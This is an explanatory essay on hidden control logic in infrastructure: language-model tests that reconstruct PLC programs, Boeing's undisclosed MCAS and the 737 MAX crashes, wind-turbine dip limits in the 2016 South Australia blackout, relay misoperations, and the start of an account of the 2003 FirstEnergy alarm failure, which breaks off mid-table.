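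The tool can only find the right source if it is in the folder. The ranking also relies partly on names that survived in the compiled files, and Jia and colleagues leave files without those names for later work. Many of the mistakes involved closely related programs, such as two versions of a storage routine for 16 and 32 items. Such mistakes may matter more on a real site than in the test, because the old versions on a drive are likely to be closely related. The tool also replaces most numbers with a generic "constant" label before it compares structure. Two drain-pump programs that differed only in starting at 70% or 80% would therefore probably get the same score, and that may be the difference the engineer wants to find.

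### Language models as readers of old logic

Ogundare and colleagues had a language model describe every rung of ladder logic in ordinary sentences. They used the descriptions to reject inconsistent translations, but did not grade them as explanations. No published test seems to have scored whether a model can correctly say why a rule exists, though tests from 2025 and 2026 measure related skills.

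The most impressive of these is *Trace2ST* (Chang and Khan, 2026), which tested whether a language model could reproduce the behaviour of a PLC program without seeing it. The model received a summary of the PLC's recorded inputs and outputs and wrote a program to match. Software then ran that program on the recorded inputs and returned any mismatches to the model, up to three times. The 47 test programs included alarms, a traffic light and interlocks, and each recording covered 4,000 scans, or less than seven minutes. The model's version reproduced the recording exactly for 43 programs. On new inputs of the same kind, it agreed with the original on 94% of scans on average, and matched perfectly for 25 of the 45 programs that could be scored. A conventional method that builds a table of states from the recording reached 40%, largely because it can't represent a timer directly.

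Most of the errors were in parts of the program that the recording did not cover. When Chang and Khan designed inputs to trigger rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault, agreement for one reconstructed pulse generator fell from 100% to 13%. They then gave the model a second recording that included such events. For 31 programs with errors, average agreement on new inputs of that kind rose from 80% to 98%.

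The second recording is easy to make in a laboratory, where the original program is available to run. A waterworks can't stage a flood, and its operators may reasonably refuse to let anyone trip equipment as a test, although some of the recording could be made on a spare PLC on a bench. Plant archives also typically store one sample a second, which misses most of the scans. Even a recording of a few years would miss a rule like the sealed box's lockout after 10,000 starts. The programs in the test were fairly small, and every model came from one company's model family.

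Still, Chang and Khan's results suggest that losing variable names makes it less difficult to recover a program's behaviour than one might expect. When they replaced all the names with neutral ones, agreement on new inputs fell only from 100% to about 97%. They also tested the method on a rig where a real Siemens controller ran a simulated water treatment process. The model recovered a rule that switches a pump partly according to the load on a simulated power plant, with thresholds at 346 and 352 megawatts. The rule tracked the pump closely on held-out data, but the recording does not show why anyone chose the 352-megawatt threshold.

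Thirty of the 47 programs came with written requirements, 275 in all, and the original programs violated two of these requirements. One program let a user set the "high-high" alarm limit below the "high" limit. A tool that copied the originals perfectly would have copied both faults, and nobody could have recognised them as faults without the requirements.

It seems plausible that models will soon infer purpose as well, as Bozzelli did when he guessed at the compressors, at least for common equipment such as drain pumps, of which they have probably seen many examples. A good guess that somebody then checks against a wire or a screen could save days of work. But Bozzelli had the screens and a colleague who was working on them. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, point out that existing assistants for PLC programming keep no lasting knowledge of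 the particular plant, and propose one that would take in the plant's own information and help with explanation and debugging.

Such an assistant would also need to read old drawings. *Enginuity* (2026) tested models on diagrams from US military service manuals. The models found 61% to 87% of the labelled parts, but scored only 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5 on 60 expert-written questions that required reasoning about a diagram. There is even less evidence for compiled programs. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models that recover source code, notes that no earlier evaluation had covered the processors of embedded systems, the small built-in computers that include PLCs.

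The dead condition on the drain pump, "and not B3/21", would be difficult for all of these methods. A person reading the uploaded program will find it, and a language model could describe it accurately, but neither can tell from the code whether it once belonged to a contractor or to a river gauge. A model built from recordings might leave it out, because an input that is always off has no effect on the pump. The new program would then match the old one on every scan in the archive and be slightly easier to read, but it would lack the last remaining evidence of a possible flood protection.

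## The Boeing 737 MAX function that pilots were not told about

Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to the 737 MAX airliner but left it out of the pilots' manuals and training. MCAS is an example of withheld logic, meaning rules that their maker understands but has not shown to the operator, who in this case is the pilot. Boeing's engineers knew why they had added MCAS, whereas nobody at the waterworks could say what the dead condition on the drain pump was for.

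Two MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. The case is useful here, although an airliner isn't infrastructure in the usual sense, because flight recorders show what the automation and the crew each did from second to second, and few waterworks have records this detailed. Most of the details come from the 2019 *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* on the first crash, published by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

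### A rule about the tail

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous generation of 737s. Tests and analysis by Boeing suggested that the engines would change how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Certification rules don't allow the controls to get lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training. MCAS served to meet the rules and keep the handling similar by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

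In the notation of the drain pump, a simplified version of the rule is:

NOSE DOWN = FLAPS UP and not AUTOPILOT and ANGLE > LIMIT and READY

The flaps are wing panels that pilots extend for take-off and landing. LIMIT varies with speed. READY is a stored bit, like the drain pump's RUN. MCAS moves the stabiliser once and then waits. If the angle falls far enough, MCAS moves the stabiliser back. Pilots can also move the stabiliser, using electric trim switches on their control wheels. Five seconds after they do, READY comes back on, and MCAS pushes the nose down again if the measured angle is still too high.

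This works if the reading is correct, or if the pilots trim the aircraft all the way back to balance each time, as Boeing assumed they would. If the sensor always reads too high, each correction by the pilots leads to another nose-down movement.

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Each of the two flight control computers reads the sensor on its own side. The computers alternate from flight to flight, starting with the left one after power-up, so a bad left sensor could trigger MCAS on one flight and not affect it on the next.

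On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stops the trim motor from moving the stabiliser nose-down. That would have stopped MCAS from working, so Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active. A pilot who relied on experience in the older aircraft would have wrongly expected pulling back to stop the nose-down trim.

In the first design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. Flight tests showed that it needed larger movements at low speed, so Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees and reassessed the hazards in 2016. The stabiliser can travel only 4.2 degrees nose-down from level, which would take seven movements at the old limit and two at the new one.

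### Out of the manual

In March 2016 Boeing began proposing to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that MCAS be removed from the crew operations manual and the table of differences between the MAX and older 737s. KNKT found that the FAA accepted Boeing's reasons, though no meeting minutes formally record them. The FAA's July 2017 report on pilot training for the MAX did not list MCAS among the differences.

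Boeing argued that pilots did not need to be told about MCAS because it ran in the background without any input from the crew, who were unlikely to encounter it in normal flight. If it malfunctioned, the right response was the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which 737 pilots already had. US rules also forbid manuals to include information that is "not directly related to airworthiness or not under the control of the crew". Pilots have plenty to read, and describing every automatic function would make a manual worse.

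The argument is reasonable when MCAS works correctly. But Boeing had added the function partly so that the aircraft would pass certification, so it is hard to call MCAS unrelated to airworthiness. Boeing and the FAA also did not consider what would happen if a bad sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. Inspectors from the Indonesian regulator heard about MCAS at a briefing at Boeing's plant in April 2017, but that information did not reach the pilots' manuals.

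The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) takes a harsher view. It refers to "a plan to downplay MCAS" and includes the effect on pilot training in its account. The committee's Democratic staff produced the report, so it is not neutral, but they had some 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. They may be right, since the FAA agreed to the removal, but their reply doesn't address whether pilots needed the information. The committee answered that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulations inadequate.

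### Three seconds to respond

Boeing's safety analysis classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly notice the nose going down and the trim wheel turning, pull back on the column, and then use the trim to relieve the force on it. Boeing followed FAA guidance that a crew would respond within three seconds. Separate guidance on autopilot failures allows at least one second to recognise a problem and three more to react.

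MCAS moved the stabiliser about 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move it 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in a little over nine. The House Committee describes a 10-second MCAS test scenario by one of Boeing's own test pilots as "catastrophic", and ten seconds is long enough for the full movement.

Boeing pointed to simulator tests in which pilots let MCAS run to its limit and beyond, then recovered using the control column alone. But KNKT found that these tests covered the 0.6-degree limit at high speed, not the 2.5-degree limit at low speed. The tests also did not simulate a faulty sensor, which sets off several other warnings at the same time. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected pilots to counter each one with trim.

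The "major" rating also made it acceptable to rely on one sensor. A major failure could have a probability of up to 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, while a "hazardous" one had to be rarer than 1 in 10 million. KNKT estimated from the MAX fleet's flying hours that a sensor failed about once in a million hours. That estimate is very rough because it is based on a single failure, but at that rate the design meets the first standard and misses the second by a factor of ten.

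So Boeing's engineers could have explained MCAS's rule to pilots, but they had not worked out what it would do if a sensor was faulty and the pilot trimmed for a second or two at a time. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff that MCAS had been extended to low speed but didn't update the stabiliser's safety assessment, and KNKT thinks the FAA's flight control specialists may have missed the change. Even a complete manual entry in 2017 could have told pilots only what Boeing knew at the time.

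### Denpasar to Jakarta

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The new sensor read 21 degrees too high. When the aircraft took off that night, the captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and ran for about 96 minutes, until landing.

The captain had discussed the new sensor with the engineer before the flight. He compared the cockpit displays, decided that his own were wrong, and gave control to the first officer. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, said that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided that he had a runaway stabiliser and used the cutout switches to cut power to the trim motor. A few minutes later he restored power, the nose-down trim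 came back almost at once, and he cut the power again. The crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

The Jakarta Post's *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Lion Air's 737* (2019) relied on unnamed sources who said the third pilot had told the crew to cut the power. KNKT later credited him with noticing the dive and the captain with identifying the fault. Either way, the pilots stopped MCAS without having heard of it. This took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, 55 times the four seconds in the autopilot guidance, and MCAS activated 12 times during that time.

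The comparison is a little unfair, because the crew did react quickly. KNKT found that pilots on both Lion Air flights pulled back on the column within two or three seconds. Working out that the stabiliser was the problem took minutes. Boeing's analysis allowed time for a reflex, but the crew first had to diagnose the problem with the stick shaker rattling and several warnings on display.

By the end, the captain could say what the aircraft was doing and how to stop it, but not why it was happening. In a safety report to the airline, he wrote that the Speed Trim System was "running to the wrong direction" and that he suspected a difference in speed readings. This was a good guess, since MCAS is formally part of the Speed Trim System, but he didn't identify the angle-of-attack sensor.

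In the maintenance log, the captain entered the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light. He did not mention the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches, which someone had returned to their normal position after landing. An engineer in Jakarta worked on the altitude warning, flushed some air-pressure lines, and released the aircraft to fly in the morning.

### Lion Air 610

The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board and the bad sensor still installed. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of the earlier faults between the pilots. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, followed by warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

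About two minutes after take-off, the crew finished retracting the flaps, and the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again eight seconds after they had reached the up position. Under the rule, extending them switched MCAS off, and KNKT's timeline shows no MCAS activation while the flaps were out, although other automatic trimming continued. Neither pilot had any way of knowing that the flap position affected MCAS, and the crew later began to retract the flaps again, without any recorded discussion. The flaps reached the up position at 06:25:27, and MCAS activated in the same second.

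MCAS activated 26 times in the last six and a half minutes. The captain was flying for the first 21 activations and usually countered each with several seconds of nose-up trim. He mostly kept the cockpit stabiliser indicator, which reads 0 at full nose-down and 4 at level, near 5 or above. The first officer looked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist and then read it aloud. It was the wrong checklist for the trim problem, and it did not clearly fit the airspeeds either, because the two readings differed by about 15 knots and the checklist's threshold was 20. Air traffic control also gave the crew eight heading changes, because they had reported a flight control problem but had not declared an emergency.

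At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The recorder shows what followed.

| MCAS starts | Nose-down movement | Lowest trim reading | First officer's nose-up trim | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | 1 second | Not listed |
| 06:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 5 seconds | 65 lb |
| 06:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds | 82 lb |
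| 06:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds | 93 lb |
| 06:31:53 | Until the recording ended | | | |

Over the four complete cycles, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for 10. With the flaps up, each second of MCAS trim also moved the stabiliser further than a second of the pilot's trim. The first officer was pulling on the control column with more than the 75 pounds of force that certification rules allow for a short two-handed effort, but the aircraft kept descending and hit the sea with everyone on board.

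KNKT criticizes the crew. According to their training records, the first officer had trouble with aircraft handling and checklists, and the captain needed to improve his crew coordination. The captain's trimming was working, but he either didn't think to tell the first officer about it or didn't have time. He may have assumed that any pilot would trim when the control column felt heavy.

### Ethiopian 302

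After the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin instructing pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure if a faulty angle-of-attack reading caused unwanted nose-down trim. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators around the world, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to give pilots these instructions but did not require formal training.

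On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. Shortly afterwards, the left angle-of-attack sensor read 74.5 degrees and the right one 15.3. KNKT's summary of the preliminary Ethiopian findings lists four automatic nose-down commands and three movements of the stabiliser. The crew countered with electric trim, carried out the runaway stabiliser checklist, and moved the cutout switches. They then found they could not trim by hand. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing everyone on board.

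The switches cut power to the motor, which stops MCAS but also stops the pilots' electric trim, so the stabiliser stays where it was. If it is well out of position, the pilots can only bring it back with the hand wheel. The earlier Lion Air crew could use the wheel, but the Ethiopian crew could not.

Investigators still disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the final Ethiopian report blamed Boeing alone and called the dive "unrecoverable". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) disagreed, holding that a crew that followed the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. French investigators also criticized the report. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* says that the NTSB accepted MCAS as a cause but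 wanted to add the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and poor management of engine thrust.

### Whether disclosure would have prevented the crashes

People often say that the passengers would be alive if Boeing had told the pilots about MCAS. That is true only if the crews lacked this information, having it would probably have helped them identify the fault sooner, and identifying the fault would have been enough to save the aircraft.

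The Lion Air crews did lack information about MCAS, but the Ethiopian case is less clear. The Ethiopian report criticised the lack of MCAS documentation for crews. The NTSB called this misleading because Boeing had given the information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. But a bulletin to an airline does not give pilots practice in a simulator, and Boeing had designed the aircraft so that pilots would not need simulator training.

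A crew who knew the rule would quite likely have identified the fault sooner, as KNKT also believes. A runaway stabiliser normally keeps moving, but MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed and started again five seconds after they stopped trimming, so it didn't look like the fault they had learned about. A crew who knew the rule could have recognised this pattern. They would also have had more ways to respond. Extending the flaps stops MCAS, and so does leaving the electric trim alone after one activation, because nothing then sets READY again. Few pilots would think of the second option by themselves, because it means holding a heavy column without trimming.

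There are also reasons to doubt that telling pilots about MCAS would have helped. The Lion Air 610 first officer took minutes to find a checklist that appears in an index on the handbook's cover. If he had read a paragraph about MCAS a year earlier, he might not have remembered it, particularly among so many other warnings. The noise of the stick shaker may also have hidden the sound of the trim wheel turning.

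The flight from Denpasar shows that identifying the fault could be enough to prevent a crash. Lion Air 610's captain kept the aircraft under control for more than five minutes and had time to use the switches. The Ethiopian crew did use them and still crashed. If the US investigators are right, that crew needed to trim the nose back up before cutting the power, so they needed to know the order of the steps and the reason for it. If the Ethiopian investigators are right, knowledge would not have helped by then. The Ethiopian crash is therefore evidence against the claim that telling pilots which procedure to use would have been enough, but it is much weaker evidence about what proper training could have done.

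Disclosure might have helped more on the ground. If the captain from Denpasar had known that a bad angle-of-attack reading could move the stabiliser, he might have written that in the log. The missing AOA DISAGREE message mattered even more. Boeing's design called for it whenever the two sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds, but the MAX software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20% of airlines had bought the display, but Lion Air had not. Boeing found the error in 2017, decided that it didn't affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

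Pilots who had flown the older 737 could reasonably have taken the missing message as a sign that the sensors agreed. KNKT thinks the Denpasar crew would most likely have reported the message if it had appeared. The repair instructions for that message require a check of the sensor values, so the Jakarta engineer would have had a good chance of finding the 21-degree error before the aircraft flew again, without knowing anything about MCAS.

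Many other changes would probably have prevented the Lion Air crash as well. Molloy (2019) points out in *Lion Air Flight 610* that KNKT listed nine contributing factors, and that Boeing's part alone would not have caused the accident. A proper test of the new sensor in Denpasar might have been enough to prevent it. Telling the pilots about the function would have improved the odds on Lion Air 610, perhaps considerably, but the change most likely to have prevented both crashes is having the function also use the second sensor, because in both cases that sensor disagreed with the faulty one by more than 20 degrees.

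### The changes Boeing planned

Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* includes Boeing's October 2019 description of its MCAS redesign. MCAS would compare both sensors and turn on only if they agreed. It would activate only once in response to a false reading, and pilots could always overcome its movement with the control column. Boeing also told KNKT that the AOA DISAGREE message would work before the MAX returned to service, and that airlines that already had the aircraft could activate it.

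The message is the only one of these changes that gives pilots something new to see. The other three make MCAS safer for a pilot who doesn't understand it, which is sensible given how little time both crews had to work it out, but they don't show whether MCAS is acting. The House Committee says that Boeing had earlier rejected an indicator light for MCAS, and Boeing's list of changes doesn't include one. The most direct sign that something is moving the stabiliser is still the trim wheel beside the pilots' seats, which also turns when the autopilot or the pilots are trimming.

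## Vendor code and settings that grid operators cannot see

The dispatchers in a power grid's control room depend on equipment from dozens of manufacturers, and their employer may own none of it, so they can't take their questions to a single manufacturer as an airline can with its aircraft. In South Australia, for example, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the power system, but ElectraNet owns the high-voltage lines, and energy companies own the wind farms and gas plants. Much of this equipment follows rules and acts in less than a second, without waiting for the control room.

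### Relays, inverters and models

A protection relay measures the current and voltage on a line and opens the circuit breakers when it detects a fault, such as a short circuit through a fallen tower. The line's owner chooses the relay's settings, including how much current counts as a fault and how long to wait before opening the breakers. The fault lowers the voltage over a wide area until the breakers open, usually about a tenth of a second later.

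Generators need to ride through such a dip, which means staying connected and returning to normal output afterwards. A large spinning generator at a gas plant does this mainly through its mass and momentum. Most modern wind turbines and all solar plants connect to the grid through power electronics, such as the inverters that turn a solar panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current. How they respond to a dip depends largely on software that the manufacturer wrote.

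Dispatchers see a wind farm's output on their screens, but not the rules that determine what the turbines will do during a fault. Before a wind farm connects to the grid, its owner gives AEMO a simulation model, which AEMO's engineers test with simulated faults. Manufacturers often compile these models to protect their designs, so the engineers can run them but can't read the code, and have to trust that the manufacturer included everything that affects how the turbines respond.

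### Six voltage dips

On 28 September 2016, tornadoes damaged three transmission lines in South Australia. The damage and an earlier fault in Adelaide caused six voltage dips in about a minute and a half. At the time, wind farms were supplying almost half of the state's demand of 1,826 MW, and about a third was coming from neighbouring Victoria. AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017) reconstructs what followed.

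The turbines could withstand each of the dips. But many of them also counted dips, by a rule that looks roughly like this in the notation of the drain pump:

RUN = (DIPS in the last two minutes) ≤ LIMIT

A turbine counted a dip when the voltage at its terminals fell below a threshold of between 80% and 90% of normal, depending on the turbine. Once the count exceeded the limit, the turbine disconnected, stopped or cut its output, even if the voltage had recovered. The rule was sensible because each dip strains the tower and drive train, and heats resistors that need time to cool.

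| Wind farms | Limit | Dips counted | Output at 16:18:08 | Output at 16:18:15.4 | Limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallett, Hallett Hill, The Bluff, North Brown Hill, Clements Gap | 2 | 3 | 226 MW | 28 MW | 6 or more |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North and South | 5 | 6 | 191 MW | −3 MW | 20 |
| Mt Millar | None of this kind | 5 | 67 MW | 2 MW | Not applicable |
| Canunda, Lake Bonney, Waterloo | 10 where known | 0 to 6 | 393 MW | 351 MW | Unchanged |

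The five wind farms in the top row began to shut down at the fourth dip. Most of their turbines had counted only three, probably because the first dip was too shallow to reach their threshold. An engineer would have needed to know both the threshold and the limit to predict the shutdown. About six seconds after the fourth dip, the last dip took Hornsdale and Snowtown over their limit of five. Mt Millar's turbines drop to zero output during any deep dip and recover slowly, so they were also producing almost nothing.

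Nine wind farms lost 456 MW of output in less than seven seconds, and high winds account for only about 35 MW of that. More power flowed in from Victoria to replace it, until a protection scheme detected that the Victorian and South Australian grids were falling out of step and opened the connection, cutting off about 900 MW. The frequency then fell too fast for South Australia's automatic load shedding, which disconnects some customers to keep the power on for the rest. At 16:18:16 the whole state, about 850,000 customers, lost power. AEMO's simulations indicate that the state would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had kept running.

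The dispatchers had about seven seconds between the first shutdowns and the blackout, too little time for a better display to help. Just before the storm damage, their tools had shown the grid as secure. These tools check the losses that AEMO considers credible, and the largest loss of generation on that list was about 260 MW. The dispatchers needed to know before the storm how the turbines would respond to the damage.

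### How AEMO found the limits

AEMO did not know that the turbines counted dips. None of the models it had received for the affected wind farms, or for any other turbines, included the feature, so reading the models' code would not have revealed it.

The engineers' tests would not have revealed the limit either. They usually simulated the faults that pull the voltage lowest and last longest, which shows whether a turbine can survive a severe dip but not how many dips it will accept. AEMO rarely tests a real wind farm by deliberately causing a fault, since that could damage equipment or the grid. Instead, it relied on recordings of how wind farms behaved during ordinary faults over the years. In those recordings, a turbine with a limit of five dips looks the same as one with no limit until the sixth dip. AEMO had heard of no earlier case in Australia or abroad.

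AEMO's preliminary report on the blackout put the lost wind generation at 315 MW. Power had changed faster than SCADA could capture, so AEMO gathered high-speed recordings from the wind farms. When it asked the owners and manufacturers what had caused the shutdowns, they explained the limits. From 3 October, AEMO treated the loss of several wind farms at once as a credible event and restricted their output until the owners raised the limits. The owners said they could raise them somewhat without harming the turbines, so the old limits were stricter than the machines required.

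On 3 March 2017, three faults hit the South Australian grid within two seconds. The wind farms that had previously been limited to riding through two faults rode through all three, and AEMO thinks the old settings would probably have disconnected some or all of their turbines. But gas generators failed. In the Parliament of South Australia (2017), the state's treasurer quoted AEMO's Dr Marxsen as saying that gas generators caused the March "near miss" and that coal and gas units had failed in 2003 and 2004. Marxsen blamed "complex software control systems" in every case. The treasurer was defending the government's energy plan and had reason to choose that quotation, but it suggests that wind farms are not the only generators with hidden rules about voltage dips.

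### Solar plants in Texas and Spain

American regulators have found similar problems at solar plants. In 2021, a fault near Odessa, Texas, directly removed 192 MW and led to the loss of 1,100 MW of solar power at plants as far as 200 miles away, according to pv magazine USA's *NERC Category 2 wake-up call* (2026). In 2022, a routine fault in the same area led to the loss of 2,555 MW of solar and conventional generation. pv magazine's *Inverter-based resource performance history leads to US regulatory change* (2026) attributes this to inverters that did not ride through properly, and adds that planners needed better models of how inverters behave during faults.

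NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has responded with new standards. One requires solar, wind and battery plants to stay connected through defined swings in voltage and frequency. Another requires them to record faults at a rate of at least 64 samples per cycle, or 3,840 samples a second on a 60-hertz grid, far more often than SCADA polls a site. The owner then has 90 days to report what happened and why. These recordings can show that an inverter has a hidden limit, but only after the limit has taken effect. To get better information in advance, NERC has also petitioned for new standards on the data that go into grid models and on checking those models against reality (Federal Register, 2026).

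The investigation of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 also considered settings and visibility. The expert panel of ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, found that many factors had interacted, including gaps in voltage control and generator disconnections in Spain. Meyer-Tien explains in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that the rules allowed generators to switch off at 435 or 440 kilovolts, which left too small a margin above normal operation. Unlike South Australia's dip limits, these thresholds were in the rules, so the blackout could have happened even if grid operators knew about them.

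Small solar installations were harder to observe. Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* lists the poor visibility of distributed generation among the root causes. Digital Substation reports elsewhere that the grid also had too few high-speed recorders for the panel to fully reconstruct the oscillations before the blackout. The investigators worked for months and produced a 472-page report, but they could not answer every question about what the grid had done.

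### Why the control room doesn't know

Grid operators may not know a setting because the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, because nobody has asked for it, or because the manufacturer and owner don't know it either.

In South Australia, the owners and manufacturers supplied most of the dip limits once AEMO asked for them, so the case is a poor example of companies refusing to disclose settings. Manufacturers do have commercial reasons to keep their designs secret, and Boeing withheld information about MCAS from pilots.

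The Australian shutdowns are a much better example of nobody asking about the settings than of operators being unable to see them. Australia's performance standards for generators did not include a specific requirement that would have prevented the shutdowns. AGL, which had wind farms on the affected grid, said its turbines had performed in accordance with their design, the standards and their licences, and AEMO's findings broadly support this. In North America, NERC left many smaller solar and wind plants largely outside its rules until it required them to register by May 2026.

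The same gap has appeared with data centres, which can disconnect from the grid during a fault and leave it with too much power. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* reports that NERC evaluated about 33,300 MW of data-centre load and found that grid models could not predict how 77% of it would behave during a disturbance. NERC said this was because many utilities and grid operators lacked adequate procedures for dealing with these customers.

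There is less evidence of manufacturers and owners losing track of their own settings, but AEMO found some. Six months after the blackout, it still could not confirm the dip limits at three South Australian wind farms. Two of the companies that ran them had not replied, and a third said it could not provide the information. That company may have lost its records or been waiting for an answer from the manufacturer. At another wind farm, the owner did not at first know that current sensors had been connected backwards, which made the equipment that supports the grid's voltage respond in unexpected ways.

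These reasons need different remedies. A grid operator can overcome refusal by making disclosure a condition of connection, and can correct its own failure to ask with a better list of questions. When the owner doesn't know the answer, someone has to test the equipment or record what it does.

### Relays with the wrong settings

The company that owns a protection relay usually has its settings on file and chose many of them itself, so relays are a rough test of how much disclosure can achieve. If access to the settings were enough, few relays should act wrongly because of them.

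NERC collects reports of misoperations, in which a protection system trips when it shouldn't, trips too slowly, or fails to trip when it should. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations during 2024, a rate of 5.6%, down from 6.4% in 2020. The most common causes were incorrect settings and relay failures. Misoperations contributed to 34 of the year's 60 reportable transmission events.

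WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) attributes 41% of misoperations on the western grid to incorrect settings and 14% to relay failures. Incorrect settings were still the leading cause there in the last three months of 2025, with 17 cases, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*. Another 10 cases came from mistakes staff left behind after working on the equipment. In ReliabilityFirst's region, relay failures caused more misoperations than incorrect settings did. Its *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* attributes 29 of 133 misoperations to relay failures and 23 to incorrect settings. The owners could not establish a cause for another 15.

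It is hard to tell how many of these relays had a mistake in their logic rather than a wrong number. In its analysis of an earlier year, WECC's *2022 Protection Systems Performance Report* combined incorrect settings, logic errors and design errors in a single category. A wrong delay and an "or" where the scheme needed "and" would both count towards the same total.

Misoperations are only an indirect measure of opacity. Relays work properly about 94% of the time that they act, and a misoperation caused by a worn-out component doesn't involve hidden information. The figures also leave out relays with bad settings that no fault has yet exposed. But in 41% of the western grid's 213 misoperations, or about 87 cases in one year, the owner could have read the setting beforehand and either didn't or failed to see that it was wrong. Sending the same file to the control room would have given the dispatchers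 an incorrect setting to rely on. MRO, the equivalent body for the Midwest, recommends better development of settings, design review and testing, and warns that rushed construction can leave too little time to check a protection scheme before it goes into service.

### More settings than anyone can read

NERC counts 30,014 transmission circuits above 100 kilovolts in North America. If each had one relay at each end, and each relay had 100 settings that mattered, the total would be about six million. Reading them all once, at ten seconds each, would take one person eight years of full-time work. The real number of settings could be much higher or lower, and many companies share the work, but no dispatcher could learn more than a small part of them. As with the million-line program, reading them one at a time would also miss interactions, such as those between automatic protections in the 2011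 Southwest blackout.

However, the South Australian blackout shows that disclosing even a few numbers can be very useful. The relevant limits on voltage dips fit in a small table, and a limit of two should have worried a competent engineer who saw it. When a line trips, its breakers often close again automatically in case the fault has cleared. If it hasn't, the voltage dips a second time, as it did after the last fault before the blackout. A single damaged line could therefore use up the whole limit, and one more dip within two minutes would shut down the turbines. AEMO restricted the wind farms within days of the blackout, and by the following March the owners had raised most of the limits, which they could have done a year earlier.

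It is less certain that disclosure would have helped if the numbers had arrived on the day of the storm. The forecast did not include tornadoes, and AEMO had judged that the weather did not justify extra precautions against losing several lines. AEMO would have needed to know the limit and to expect enough dips to exceed it. To learn the limit, someone would have had to single it out from a wind turbine's many other settings as worth asking about.

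Grid operators can avoid some of this work by specifying what equipment must do and leaving the settings to the manufacturer, as NERC's new ride-through standard does. Dispatchers then need to remember only that the plant meets the requirement, not its individual settings, although somebody still has to verify this. The requirement also has to cover the right events. In South Australia, every turbine that shut down after too many voltage dips could have passed a test that required it to ride through any one of them.

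## The alarm system that failed without a sign in the 2003 blackout

AEMO learned about the hidden limits on voltage dips because the turbines shut down, but a silent failure gives nobody a reason to look. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working 51 minutes before the first of three major power lines went out of service, and its control room operators took nearly an hour and a half to notice the software failure. That afternoon about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

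The software that produced the control room's status and limit alarms followed only rules that people had written. It was part of XA/21, an energy management system from General Electric (GE) that FirstEnergy had used since 1995.

### What failed and who knew

Investigators for the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated that at 15:05, just before the first major line failed, the grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Two other organisations were also watching parts of the grid: American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility that owned one end of the Star–South Canton line, and the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the regional coordinator that was supposed to spot problems across several utilities.

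| Time | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm reaches the control room | Probably nobody |
| 14:20–14:25 | Some remote terminals stop | Computer staff, by automatic page |
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton trips and reconnects | AEP, which calls FirstEnergy at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | The primary alarm server fails | Computer staff, by page |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails | Computer staff, by page |
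| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin trips | Nobody in either control room |
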